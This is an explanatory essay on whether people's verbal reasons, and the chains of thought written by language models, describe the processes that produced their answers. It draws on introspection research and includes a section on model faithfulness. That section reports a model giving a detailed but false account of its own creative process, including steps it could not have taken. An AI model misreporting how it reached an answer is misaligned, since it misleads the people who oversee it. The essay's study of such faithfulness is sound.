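# Does Verbal Reasoning Describe How We Think? Evidence from People and Language Models

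## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A verbal report is a person's spoken or written account of their own thinking. Psychologists have relied on such reports, and argued over them, since the first psychology laboratories. The debate now includes language models, the programs behind chatbots, because many of these write out a series of steps before they give an answer, and readers naturally take the steps as a record of how the model reached it. Researchers disagree about how well the words describe the process that produced the answer, both in people and in language models.

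Suppose someone asks a woman to work out 17 × 24 in her head. Few people know the product by heart, so she goes through steps: 17 times 20 is 340, 17 times 4 is 68, and together they make 408. If asked how she did it, she can recite the steps, and anyone can check that they lead to 408. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Of 2 Minds*, uses this sum as his example of slow thinking. By his account, she recalls a procedure she learned at school, then has to remember an intermediate result while keeping her place. Her pupils widen with the effort and shrink again when she finds the answer or gives up.

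Then the questioner asks why she likes a certain friend. She answers just as readily that he is funny, loyal and a good listener. All of this may be true, but it is unclear whether it is why she likes him. She may know other funny, loyal people she doesn't much like, and her liking for him may owe more to the two years they happened to spend in the same office. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) open *Telling More Than We Can Know* with both "Why do you like him?" and "How did you solve this problem?". They remark that people readily explain why they like someone but are stumped when asked how they came up with their mother's maiden name. Their explanation, that people judge which cause is plausible instead of observing the real one, is the best-known challenge to verbal reports.

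### Three things an account may be

Her account may be a report of the process that produced her answer. In that case, the process also left some trace, and her words come from that trace. Her account may instead be a justification made afterwards, where the answer came from causes she may know nothing about and she then found reasons that make sense of it. Or the words may be part of the process, so that without them she would have reached a different answer or none.

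Experiments can help distinguish these possibilities because they imply different results when the process behind an answer, or the words, are changed. If the account is a report, reaching the same answer by a different process should produce different words. If it is a justification, the words may well be the same whatever the process was. If the words help produce the answer, preventing or altering them should change the answer.

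Two terms belong with the second possibility. Rationalisation means giving reasons for a result that other causes produced. Confabulation means sincerely giving a false account of oneself, and it differs from lying because the speaker does not know the account is false. A justification made afterwards can also happen to be right, so the accuracy of an account does not by itself show where it came from. If the friend's loyalty really did cause the liking, but she mentions loyalty only because it is the sort of thing people like their friends for, then her answer is true but she did not get it by looking into her own mind.

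One account can be all three in different parts. If she does the multiplication aloud, saying "three hundred and forty" may keep the number available until she needs it for the addition, in which case the words are part of the process. When she says that she multiplied by four next, she is reporting a step. If she adds that she began with the tens because it is easier that way, she may well be justifying the step, since she may have begun there only because a teacher trained her to. What she says about the friend is mixed in the same way. She may accurately report that a memory of his kindness has just come to mind, infer that the kindness is why she likes him, and like him a little more because she said so. We therefore have to ask whether particular statements are true descriptions, since asking this of verbal accounts in general is of little use.

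### Contents, processes and the time of the report

The contents of thought are what a person has in mind at a given moment, such as a number, an image, a feeling, or a sentence of inner speech (silent talking to oneself). The processes are the operations that produce these contents and lead from one to the next. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) gives a sample of what people say while they multiply 24 × 36 in their heads: "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see", "seven twenty". The fragments fit the method taught in schools. Four times six is 24, so one writes the 4 and carries the 2; four times three is 12, and adding the carried 2 makes 14, which gives 144; 20 times 36 is 720; and 144 plus 720 is 864. Every fragment except "let's see" names a content or a step. None of them explains how "four times six" brought 24 to mind, and the speaker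 could not explain it if asked. That retrieval happens below awareness, meaning that it affects what she does but she cannot report it.

Nisbett and Wilson rely heavily on this distinction. They grant that a person has a large store of private knowledge, including what she is attending to, what she feels and what she plans. But they doubt that she has access to her mental processes, and they think people often mistake an intermediate result for the process itself. An acquaintance of theirs was confident that he knew how he had just recalled his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. But the uncle's surname was itself an intermediate result, and he could not have said how it came to him.

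The example is a good one, but it proves less than it may seem to, because what counts as the process depends on how detailed a description one wants. The sequence 144, 720, 864 is a sufficient description for a teacher who wants to know which method a pupil used, but it does not describe the process at all for a scientist who studies how memory stores the multiplication table. A general claim that people cannot report their mental processes is therefore hard to assess until someone specifies which processes, and in how much detail. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related argument that sceptical readings of one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments fail to identify the appropriate targets of introspection.

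When a person gives a report also matters. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, call a report concurrent if the person puts information into words while attending to it, and retrospective if she is asked about something that happened earlier. Memory for the individual steps fades quickly. A general question at the end of a long session, such as "How did you do these tasks?", adds to the problem because it encourages her to piece together an answer from whatever she still recalls.

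The two opening requests differ in subject matter, but also in delay and in how general an answer they call for. She can report the steps of the multiplication as she does them. Her liking for her friend grew over months or years, so she could not have reported it forming at any single moment. The contrast between the two requests therefore does not by itself show that people have access to how they do arithmetic but not to how they come to like someone.

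### Introspection in the laboratory

People are usually said to learn such things by introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) says a process must meet at least three conditions to count as introspection: it must yield judgements about the mind rather than the outside world, about one's own mind only, and about what is happening now or happened a moment ago. Philosophers often add that introspection gives privileged access, meaning knowledge that an equally informed onlooker could not have. The third condition excludes most of what people say about why they like their friends.

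Many philosophers also require introspection to detect a state that already existed. Someone who silently says "I am now saying the word *applesauce* to myself" is right, and knows it, but he made it true by saying it. Cases like this matter here because they make it hard to distinguish reporting a thought from having one.

Philosophers since Descartes had mostly held that such self-knowledge is especially secure. The first experimental psychologists were less confident, partly because they asked harder questions, such as whether one sensation is exactly twice as intense as another. Wilhelm Wundt, who ran the leading laboratory at Leipzig, reportedly disregarded observers with fewer than 50,000 practice trials. His student Edward Titchener wrote a 1,600-page training manual for use in America. Both men faced the French philosopher Auguste Comte's 1830 objection that a thinker cannot split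 himself in two, with one half reasoning while the other watches. William James and others replied that one can report on a thought just after it has passed. Wundt replied that simple processes such as perception stay much the same when a trained observer attends to them. He excluded complex thinking from the laboratory and held that it should be studied through language, myth and custom.

A group at Würzburg around Wundt's former pupil Oswald Külpe began studying complex thinking. In 1901 Karl Marbe gave his observers two objects of the same size and shape but different weight, told them to turn over the heavier one, and then asked what they had experienced. Their choice was a judgement because it could be correct or mistaken. Marbe varied the task with sums, musical tones and questions about everyday things, looking for the experience that makes something a judgement. The observers sometimes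 had sensations and images, but nothing that marked the moment of judging. In the same year his colleagues Mayer and Orth collected 1,224 word associations from four observers, including themselves, who repeatedly had experiences they could classify neither as images nor as acts of will. In 1907 Karl Bühler went further by asking questions that took real thought. Külpe, serving as observer, needed six seconds to decide that thought can grasp its own nature. He reported that Hegel's objection to Kant had come to him complete, without words or images, and that the word "Hegel" came only afterwards.

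If these reports are right, a person can reach an answer with little or nothing in mind that would explain it, and any reasons she then gives must come from somewhere else. But the only evidence was introspection, much of it by members of the group. Wundt dismissed Bühler's procedure as a sham experiment, Titchener expected better observation to reveal faint images or bodily sensations, and neither side had a measurement that could settle the matter. *Imageless Thought* (2006) reports that the psychologist Russell Hurlburt went back to the old studies and concluded that the observers had agreed, although they are usually said to have contradicted one another.

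John Watson thought the stalemate was reason enough to give up introspection. In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, Watson (1913) wrote that when a result cannot be reproduced, physicists question the apparatus or the conditions, whereas psychologists blame the observer's lack of training. He listed imageless thought among the speculative questions that occupied the field, and proposed that psychology should predict and control behaviour and drop all mention of consciousness. A year earlier, in *The Schema of Introspection*, even Titchener (1912) had conceded that the word "introspection" was "highly equivocal".

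Watson's complaint was fair, but his remedy went further than the complaint required. A verbal report is itself behaviour, and an experimenter can compare it with response times, errors or eye movements without first assuming that it is true. Ericsson and Simon observe that behaviourists kept recording what their subjects said whenever they could treat it as a response rather than a description of the mind. Studies of introspection dwindled in the 1920s and 1930s, though psychologists never entirely abandoned them.

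### How a language model works

A language model takes in text and computes which token, a word or part of a word, is likely to come next. Software splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, then transforms the list using fixed numbers set during training, called weights. The resulting numbers at each layer, called activations, are the model's intermediate results. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one token. The software adds that token to the text and starts the next pass.

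Suppose a language model is given the text "17 × 24 =". To answer at once, it must do the arithmetic in its activations, within a fixed number of layers. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340, later passes can use the 340 as input. Later passes can also draw on activations from earlier tokens, but the top layer's result can return to the bottom layer only as a written token. The reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer is its chain of thought. It resembles the woman's spoken "three hundred and forty" and raises the same doubt, because the answer may already be fixed in the activations before the steps appear. Faithfulness is the degree to which a written explanation names the factors that caused the answer. Researchers test for it by experiment because reading the text is not enough to establish it.

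The weights come from training, which has two main stages that matter here. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next token in a very large body of text and adjust the weights after each error. The penalty for an error is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred, so the model improves by giving high probability to what people wrote. In reinforcement learning, developers have the model attempt a problem many times, reward some of the attempts, usually for a correct final answer, and adjust the weights to make similar attempts more likely.

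Neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning directly rewards a model for describing its own workings accurately. The text used in pretraining contains many descriptions by people of how they think, and a model can lower its penalty by learning to predict them. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. Comșa and Shanahan attributed the description to imitation of human self-reports. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, favours text that ends in correct answers. It tends to preserve steps that help to produce the answer, but it may also preserve steps that merely accompany a correct one.

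### What models can show about people

Models are useful for this question because researchers can measure and alter their internal process. A researcher can save every activation from a run, then repeat the run with only one word of the question changed. She can also overwrite some of the activations, or delete a line from the chain of thought, and see whether the answer changes. Nothing comparable is possible with a person, because people remember the first attempt when they begin the second, and instruments can record only a small part of their brain activity. Saved activations are still only numbers, though, and researchers have to work out what they represent.

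Findings about models do not automatically apply to people. People already think a good deal before they learn to talk about thinking, whereas models learn from what people have written about it. Similar explanations from the two are weak evidence of similar underlying processes, because pretraining teaches models to reproduce human wording whatever process produces it. Models bear more directly on claims about what is possible. The elephant poem is a counterexample to the claim that a detailed and sensible account of one's own thinking could come only from observing it, but it does not show how often people give such accounts without observing their thinking.

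## The view that verbal reasons are made up afterwards

Psychologists who think people make up their reasons after choosing rely mostly on experiments in which the experimenter arranged a cause for the choice. The experimenter therefore knew something about the choice that the chooser did not.

### Nisbett and Wilson's argument

Nisbett and Wilson started from a gap in their own field. Social psychologists in the 1960s often changed people's behaviour with instructions that they thought worked through a conscious inference, but they published almost nothing about what participants said about that inference. Nisbett had unpublished interviews from a 1966 experiment in which he and Stanley Schachter gave people increasingly strong electric shocks. They had told some of the participants that a pill would cause palpitations, trembling and butterflies in the stomach. The pill was a dummy, and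 the shocks themselves produce these symptoms. Nisbett and Schachter expected these participants to blame the pill for how they felt and so tolerate stronger shocks. They accepted four times as much current as people who could blame only the shocks.

When asked why he had taken so much shock, a participant would typically answer that he used to build radios when he was 13 or 14 and had maybe got used to shocks. Only three of 12 participants said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. When the interviewer explained the hypothesis, participants typically found it interesting and agreed that many people would probably think that way, but said that they themselves had not. Nisbett and Wilson wrote to two colleagues, Elliot Aronson and Philip Zimbardo, who had heard much the same from their own participants.

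People can be unaware of a cause in several ways. They may not know that the stimulus was there. In one experiment, people followed a voice in one ear while tones played in the other. They could not later tell the tone sequences they had heard from new ones, but they preferred the ones they had heard. People may also fail to notice their own response. George Goethals and Richard Reckman recorded high-school students' opinions on busing children to integrate schools, then had a well-prepared accomplice argue against each group's position. Most of those who had favoured busing ended up opposing it. The experimenters then asked them to recall their original opinions and warned them that these were on file. The students remembered having opposed busing all along, and none said that the discussion had changed their mind.

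Finally, a person may know both the stimulus and her response without realizing that one affected the other. Bibb Latané and John Darley found in many experiments that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. Participants always denied that the others had influenced them, whether the researchers asked tactfully or bluntly.

If people do not observe these causes, their explanations must come from somewhere else. Nisbett and Wilson found that outsiders who had only read a description of an experiment made the same mistakes as its participants. In a study of how people judge a job applicant, the participants' average reports of what had influenced them correlated between 0.77 and 0.99 with outsiders' guesses, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were using the same shared theories about what causes what. For example,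 a man who is asked why he enjoyed a party says that he liked the people there. On their account, he has asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, and then quickly checked his private knowledge to make sure that his worst enemies were not among the guests.

The theory is compatible with true reports. If a stranger walks up and hits someone, the victim will correctly explain why he dislikes the stranger, because the blow is memorable and a plausible cause of dislike. A car mechanic can say fairly accurately what he looks for in a faulty engine, because he learned the rules explicitly. But correct reports of this kind are not evidence of introspection, so Nisbett and Wilson proposed counting a report as awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who has a general description of the case. This standard is demanding but sensible, because it tests whether people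 know more about their own minds than they could infer from general knowledge of people.

### Cords, detergents and stockings

In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Participants soon found some solutions, such as lengthening a cord with an extension lead, and each time Maier asked for another. Most never found the last solution without help. When a participant had been stuck for several minutes, Maier wandered about the room and casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, the participant tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum, ran to the other cord and caught the first as it came back.

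When asked how they got the idea, people said that it had just dawned on them or that it was the only thing left. A psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the swinging cord. Maier had also shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the useful one. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped, apparently because a twirling weight looks more like the solution than a moving cord does. Nisbett and Wilson therefore doubted that even the people who had mentioned the swinging cord had observed what prompted their solution.

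In an experiment of their own, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 male students memorise pairs of words, some of them chosen to bring a particular answer to mind later. For example, a student who had learned "ocean–moon" might be more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average the pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead they said that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

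The stocking study is the best known of these experiments. The researchers set out to test whether the smell of garments affects shoppers' opinions, but found an effect of position instead. In a shop, under the guise of a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice, and most seemed worried or puzzled by the question.

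People also credited causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies lacked a passage describing the baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moved readers said they were, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Wilson and Nisbett (1978) reported both errors across four experiments, with people denying substantial influences and claiming ones that were slight or absent.

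Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had deliberately looked for situations in which they thought people would be wrong. They had also mostly failed to predict which stimuli would have an effect, and were no more accurate than their participants. The experiments show that large mistakes are possible in ordinary judgements, but they cannot show how common such mistakes are, because the situations were not a random sample of daily life.

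### Group averages and single choices

Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that Nisbett and Wilson had defined causes in a way that made them impossible for participants to observe. An experimenter finds a cause by comparing the averages of groups treated differently. Each participant is in only one group and makes one choice, so she cannot observe what she would have done in the other. Nihm (1984), in *Self-reports on mental processes*, made the same complaint ironically, writing that one could prove people lack self-insight by putting them in separate groups, deceiving them, and asking them to identify what the experimenter varied.

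In the detergent experiment, if Tide followed the average, about 20 of every 100 students who had learned "ocean–moon" named it, and about ten of them would have named it anyway. A student who says he named Tide because his mother uses it may be one of those ten, and if so, he may be right. We can't tell from the averages which students those are. The objection could therefore apply to many individual explanations. But the other ten would not have named Tide without the word pair, and the objection does not explain why almost nobody mentioned it.

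Smith and Miller also reanalysed the job-applicant experiment, because they thought the original statistical tests were inappropriate, and found clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes. Researchers have since studied whether people know more about their own choices than onlookers do. Adair and Spinner, in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), added that participants may have given the answers they thought the experimenter wanted. Nisbett and Wilson had similarly conceded that people in the stockings experiment might deny an effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

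A more specific objection is that position was not the immediate cause of anyone's choice. Smith and Miller suggested this, and Newell and Shanks develop it in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). Shoppers usually examined the stockings one pair at a time from left to right. Suppose that a shopper compares each pair with the one before and prefers the newer pair if it is no worse. Since the pairs are identical, she will finish with the one on the right. She has judged by quality, so she is correct to say so and to deny that she went by position. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views a different flat on each of four days and chooses the one he saw on Thursday. It would be odd to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced him.

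This may well be how the shoppers chose, but nobody asked them whether they had compared the pairs this way. It also doesn't explain why they called the last pair the best and praised features that all four pairs shared, since someone who follows that rule prefers the last pair because it is no worse than the others. At the least, the shoppers gave an incomplete account of a decision they had just made.

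*Telling Just What We Know*, an article on this study in the journal *Philosophy* (December 2025), distinguishes a mental process from its causes. When a shopper decides, the process includes comparing the pairs, finding one better and settling on it. The position of the stockings is a cause of that process, and there is no reason to expect introspection to reveal it. The article identifies a second confusion, between introspection and other ways of answering the question, such as remembering or reasoning about what must have happened. Both points are fair, and they undermine the claim that the stocking study shows introspection itself to be untrustworthy. They do less to defend everyday explanations. Someone who asks a friend why she bought the stockings wants to know what made her buy them, and if she answers by working out what must have happened, Nisbett and Wilson have described her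 correctly.

### Split-brain patients

The difficulty with group averages disappears if an experimenter knows what caused a particular person's action. Studies of split-brain patients come close to this. To control these patients' severe epilepsy, surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Each half receives information from the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left half produces nearly all speech.

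In the late 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a teenager known as P.S. While he looked at a central point, they briefly showed him a chicken claw on the right, which only his left hemisphere could see, and a snowy scene on the left, which only his right hemisphere could see. He then picked matching pictures from a set in full view. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left to a shovel. Asked why, he answered without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken, and that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed". The shovel matched the snow, but the left hemisphere, which was doing the talking, had seen only the claw and the left hand pointing at a shovel. In other trials the experimenters showed the right hemisphere a command to walk. When the patient got up and they asked where he was going, he said he was going to get a drink.

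Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere that continually makes sense of what a person does, feels and perceives. He thinks everyone has one, and that surgery merely exposes it by cutting off information it needs. The trial is a convincing case of confabulation, since P.S. showed no sign of guessing and had no motive to deceive. It is much weaker evidence that people with intact brains also confabulate, because their interpreter would ordinarily receive the information about the snow and might simply report it.

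Later work complicates the standard picture of these patients. In *Split Brain: Divided Perception but Undivided Consciousness* (2017), Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two of them and found that they could report where an object had appeared, in speech or with either hand, whichever side it was on, but could not compare objects on opposite sides. Some information may therefore pass between the hemispheres by other routes, or each hemisphere may control more of the body than textbooks describe. Pinto and colleagues did not repeat the shovel test, so they did not refute Gazzaniga's observation. But the patients are few, their surgery and recovery differ, and P.S. had unusually good language in his right hemisphere, so Gazzaniga's experiment is best read as proof that a person can produce a fluent false reason without noticing anything wrong.

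### Choosing cards and explaining the choice

Evidence about ordinary reasoners came from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose the cards one must turn over to find out whether every card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is A and 7, because the A might have a number other than 3 behind it and the 7 might have an A behind it, and either would break the rule. The D does not matter because the rule concerns only cards with an A, and the 3 does not matter because any letter behind it is consistent with the rule. According to Lucas (2007), a doctoral thesis on the puzzle, fewer than 10% of people choose A and 7. Most choose A and 3, or A alone.

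Wason first thought that people were trying to prove the rule true. Then Jonathan Evans and a colleague changed the rule to "If there is an A, then there is *not* a 3". Only an A paired with a 3 breaks this rule, so the correct cards are A and 3, which people tend to choose. They seem to pick whichever cards the rule mentions, and Evans called this matching bias. In one of Lucas's own experiments, all 30 students given an ordinary rule chose the card with the letter it named, 23 chose the card with the number it named, and nobody chose the other number. With "not" in the second half of the rule, 22 still chose the named letter and 16 the named number.

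Wason and Evans (1975), in *Dual Processes in Reasoning?*, asked people to explain their choices on both versions. For the rule with "not", where matching gives the correct answer, people tended to explain that the 3 might have an A behind it, which would show the rule to be false. When the same people were given the ordinary rule, they chose A and 3 again and explained that these cards could show the rule to be true. If they had made the first choice because they understood the task, they should have been able to apply that understanding to the second. Wason and Evans concluded that matching had produced both choices and that people then found reasons to fit them.

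Evans and Wason (1976) gave separate groups different solutions to a reasoning problem, told each group that its solution was correct, and asked for a justification. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they had received, and were generally very confident in them. This is limited evidence that people rationalise their own choices, because the participants were explaining an answer they had been told was correct, as a pupil might with an answer from the back of a textbook. But it does show that finding a reason easily, or being confident in it, is not a sign that the reason produced the answer.

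In his later work Evans held that people notice the matching cards before any conscious thought and then reason only to justify them. If so, they should look longer at the cards they will choose. Lucas tracked people's eyes and found that they did. In her first three experiments, average looking times ranged from 1.54 to 3.43 seconds for chosen cards and from 0.58 to 1.84 seconds for rejected ones. As she noted, a second or so is little time to build a justification, though people may do it very quickly or while rereading the rule. The result also fits the opposite order, in which people think about a card first and this sometimes leads them to choose it. Lucas cites experiments by Maxwell Roberts and Elizabeth Newton in which people who had to decide on each card within two seconds matched more often, on certain rules, than people with unlimited time, apparently because some people use the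 extra time to change their minds.

Evans and Stanovich (2013) count the 1975 paper among the origins of dual-process theories, which distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow deliberation. In a common version of these theories, deliberation corrects the mistakes of intuition. If that is what usually happens, a person who explains her correct answer may well be describing the thinking that led to it. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested this with a well-known problem in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. The answer is five cents, although ten usually comes to mind first. People first had to answer under a strict time limit while remembering a pattern of dots, and could then think for as long as they liked before giving a final answer. Many of those who ended with the correct answer had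 already given it the first time.

In *The Smart System 1* (2019), Bago and De Neys report that people who answered correctly at once often struggled to say why, and that good explanations became more common after deliberation. These later explanations were sound, but they came after the answer. The quick answers may still come from arithmetic that people once learned slowly and in words. Deliberation led others to correct a wrong first answer.

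### Theories built on the evidence

Jonathan Haidt (2001) applied the idea to morality in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*. He argues that moral verdicts usually come from quick intuitions, and that people reason afterwards, mostly to persuade others. His best-known evidence comes from responses to a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer. In a small unpublished study, Haidt and two colleagues had an interviewer challenge each reason that students gave for condemning the pair. If a student mentioned deformed children, the interviewer pointed to the contraception. Many students ran out of reasons but still said they knew the act was wrong and could not explain why, a reaction Haidt calls moral dumbfounding.

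Edward Royzman and colleagues (2015) replied in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* that most people do not believe the story's assurances. They think such an affair could well have harmed the pair, which is a good reason to disapprove, and the interviewer overruled it without answering it. People who really are dumbfounded are not confabulating, because they admit they have no reason when they could have invented one. Running out of reasons also does not show that none were ever at work, since a person may have learned the rule against incest together with its justification and kept only the rule. Haidt's model is less extreme than its title suggests. He allows that people sometimes reach a verdict by reasoning in private, and that one person's reasons can change another's intuitions.

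Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) and *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that the ability to produce reasons evolved so that people could justify themselves and convince others. If so, people should be lazy and one-sided when they argue for their own position, and much stricter with other people's arguments. Wason's card task offers some support. In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil found that only 9% of students working alone chose the correct cards, compared with 75% of small groups after discussion, which would be hard to explain if reasons had no effect on what people conclude. Mercier and Sperber can accept that speakers often find their reasons after making up their minds, and still hold that those reasons help determine what listeners conclude. It is harder to establish that reasoning evolved for persuasion, since someone who can check a colleague's argument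 can also check her own.

In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), Peter Carruthers argues that people learn what they themselves think through the same faculty that they use to work out what others think. This faculty interprets evidence. The evidence about other people is what they do and say and the situation they are in. People also have their own feelings, mental images and inner speech to go on, so they usually interpret themselves better than they interpret a stranger. But on his account they never have direct access to their own judgements and decisions. When a man silently says "I'll take the train", he hears a sentence and interprets it, just as his wife would if he said it aloud. Carruthers explains the feeling of direct access by supposing that the faculty works on the assumption that minds are transparent to themselves, so people do not notice that they are interpreting.

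Nisbett and Wilson held that people use the same causal theories to explain themselves and others, but they granted each person direct access to private knowledge such as what she is attending to. Carruthers goes further and argues that people have to interpret even their own judgements and decisions. This is hard to reconcile with reports of definite thoughts unaccompanied by words or images, such as those Külpe's observers gave at Würzburg. Carruthers has to say that the observers inferred these thoughts from the situation, too fast to notice. This is possible, but an inference that nobody can notice is hard to distinguish from direct access except by the mistakes it produces. The theory therefore depends on finding cases in which misleading evidence makes people misreport a thought they have just had.

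In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), Nick Chater goes further than any of them and denies that people have a hidden store of beliefs and motives to consult. Nisbett and Wilson think there is a true reason why someone chose the stockings, and that she merely lacks access to it. Chater argues that the mind improvises each thought as it is needed, much as a novelist makes up a character's motives when a reader asks about them. He compares this to vision. People feel that they see a whole page of print at once, but if a computer tracks their eyes and replaces every letter outside a small moving window with an x, they do not notice. The detail seems to be there because it appears wherever they look, and Chater thinks inner motives seem to be there for the same reason. He can also point to choice blindness, in which people defend an option they never chose.

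The obvious objection is that people are fairly consistent. A woman who votes for the same party for 30 years, and gives much the same reasons each time, does not seem to be making them up afresh. Chater answers that she improvises from precedent, since each thought leaves a trace that shapes later ones. But if those traces affect what she does, she could describe them well or badly, and her explanations can again be right or wrong about why she votes as she does.

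## The view that people can report their thoughts if asked in the right way

Ericsson and Simon accepted most of the results that Nisbett and Wilson had collected, but attributed them to how the experimenters had questioned participants. They thought the questions came too late or required information that had never entered the participants' minds. Under better conditions, they argued, people can report their thoughts reliably, and a theory of memory predicts which conditions work. They wrote that a psychologist needs such a theory for the same reason that a physicist who weighs things needs to know roughly how a balance works.

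### Three levels of putting thoughts into words

In Ericsson and Simon's theory, short-term memory holds whatever a person is attending to. It has room for perhaps four familiar items, and new ones push out the old. Long-term memory holds far more, but they estimate that storing a new combination of items there takes eight to ten seconds of attention, so many thoughts leave no lasting record. People should therefore be able to say what is in short-term memory while it is there, and can sometimes recover it later. For example, people can report the carried digits and intermediate results of a multiplication because they have to hold them in short-term memory for a moment.

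Some processes put only their result into short-term memory. Recognising a familiar word, for example, takes a tenth of a second or less and leaves only the word there. Practice has a similar effect on skills that a person once carried out step by step. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which makes it run much faster but leaves fewer intermediate results to inspect. A beginner may therefore be able to report steps that an expert cannot.

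Reporting can also disturb the thinking, and how much it does so should depend on what the speaker has to do to produce the words. Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalisation:

- **Level 1:** she says words that she already has in mind, such as the numbers in a sum. This should neither change her thinking nor slow it down.
- **Level 2:** she puts into words something that she has in mind in another form, such as a picture. This takes time, and she may leave things out when she is busy, but her thoughts should follow the same course.
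- **Level 3:** she has to select or explain. A driver who must name every traffic hazard has to keep checking what she sees against the instruction, and a player who must justify every move has to find reasons she might never have looked for. The extra thoughts can change what she does next.

Experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of discs from peg to peg, support the prediction about explaining. In 1962 Robert Gagné and Ernest Smith had some players give a reason for each move while they practised on small stacks. These players needed fewer moves than the others and later did better on a larger stack. Wilder and Harvey then found that players who stated their reasons silently also needed fewer moves, so the benefit came from finding reasons rather than from speaking.

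Ericsson and Simon based a method called protocol analysis on this theory. The experimenter tells participants to concentrate on the task and say whatever comes to mind, without explaining it to anyone. People, especially students, are used to explaining themselves, so Ericsson and Simon recommend starting with easy warm-up problems. The transcript of what a participant says is called a protocol.

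### Why the earlier reports went wrong

In the electric-shock experiment, the interviewer told the participant that he had taken more shock than average and asked why he thought he had. Ericsson and Simon doubt that anyone would take this as a request to search his memory. Answering from general knowledge is easier, and outsiders can do it too. Even a precise question can lead a participant to guess. If an experimenter asks "Did you use X as a subgoal?", she can say yes without remembering anything. Her report is better evidence if she names X when asked about subgoals in general, and better still if she mentions it unprompted.

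They think some participants forgot Maier's swinging cord because they had attended to it too briefly. People who said the pendulum solution came to them in a single step did not recall the hint, but everyone who described more than one step did. The psychologist Karl Duncker had similarly noticed that people who were thinking aloud often failed to mention the thing that showed them what to do, apparently because they were already doing it.

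Other processes leave nothing to report. In 1935 Rees and Israel gave people a long series of anagrams, all with their letters scrambled in the same order. People came to favour solutions that fitted this order without noticing it, although they did notice more complicated orders. Ericsson and Simon suggest that people solved the simpler anagrams too automatically to leave any intermediate steps in short-term memory.

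They found only one study that claimed to show a conflict between what people say during a task and what they do. Verplanck and Oskamp had people sort cards into two piles and state the rule they were using. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people put 71.8% of the cards in the correct pile but gave a suitable rule on only 48.4% of trials. Guessing can explain the gap, because a guess between two piles is right half the time. If people knew the answer on 43.6% of trials and guessed on the other 56.4%, they would get 43.6 + 28.2 = 71.8% right. They would then know the answer on fewer trials than they gave a suitable rule, so the result doesn't show that they knew more than they could say. When Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

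The theory explains some of Nisbett and Wilson's cases better than others. The interviewer in the stocking study asked for reasons as soon as people had chosen, so delay cannot explain their errors. The theory also risks circularity, since one can excuse any false report by supposing that the true cause never reached short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon admit that the older studies give little evidence of what participants attended to, and that their own explanations remain speculative until someone tests them directly. The psychologist Peter White reported that people describe their mental processes more accurately when they remember the events better. *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) found no evidence of this in his data or in a new experiment with 51 students. The study is small, but it suggests that remembering events better does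 not always make people's reports more accurate.

### A puzzle solved aloud

In the Game of 24, a player has to make 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number once. In this invented example, a woman has 4, 7, 8 and 8. The left column shows what she says, and the right column shows what a researcher might infer.

| What she says | What a researcher might infer |
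|---|---|
| "Eight fours, thirty-two. Take away eight, twenty-four." | She is combining the numbers in front of her to see what they make. |
| "Oh. The seven." | She has noticed that one number is left over. |
| (Four seconds of silence) | She may be trying other combinations. |
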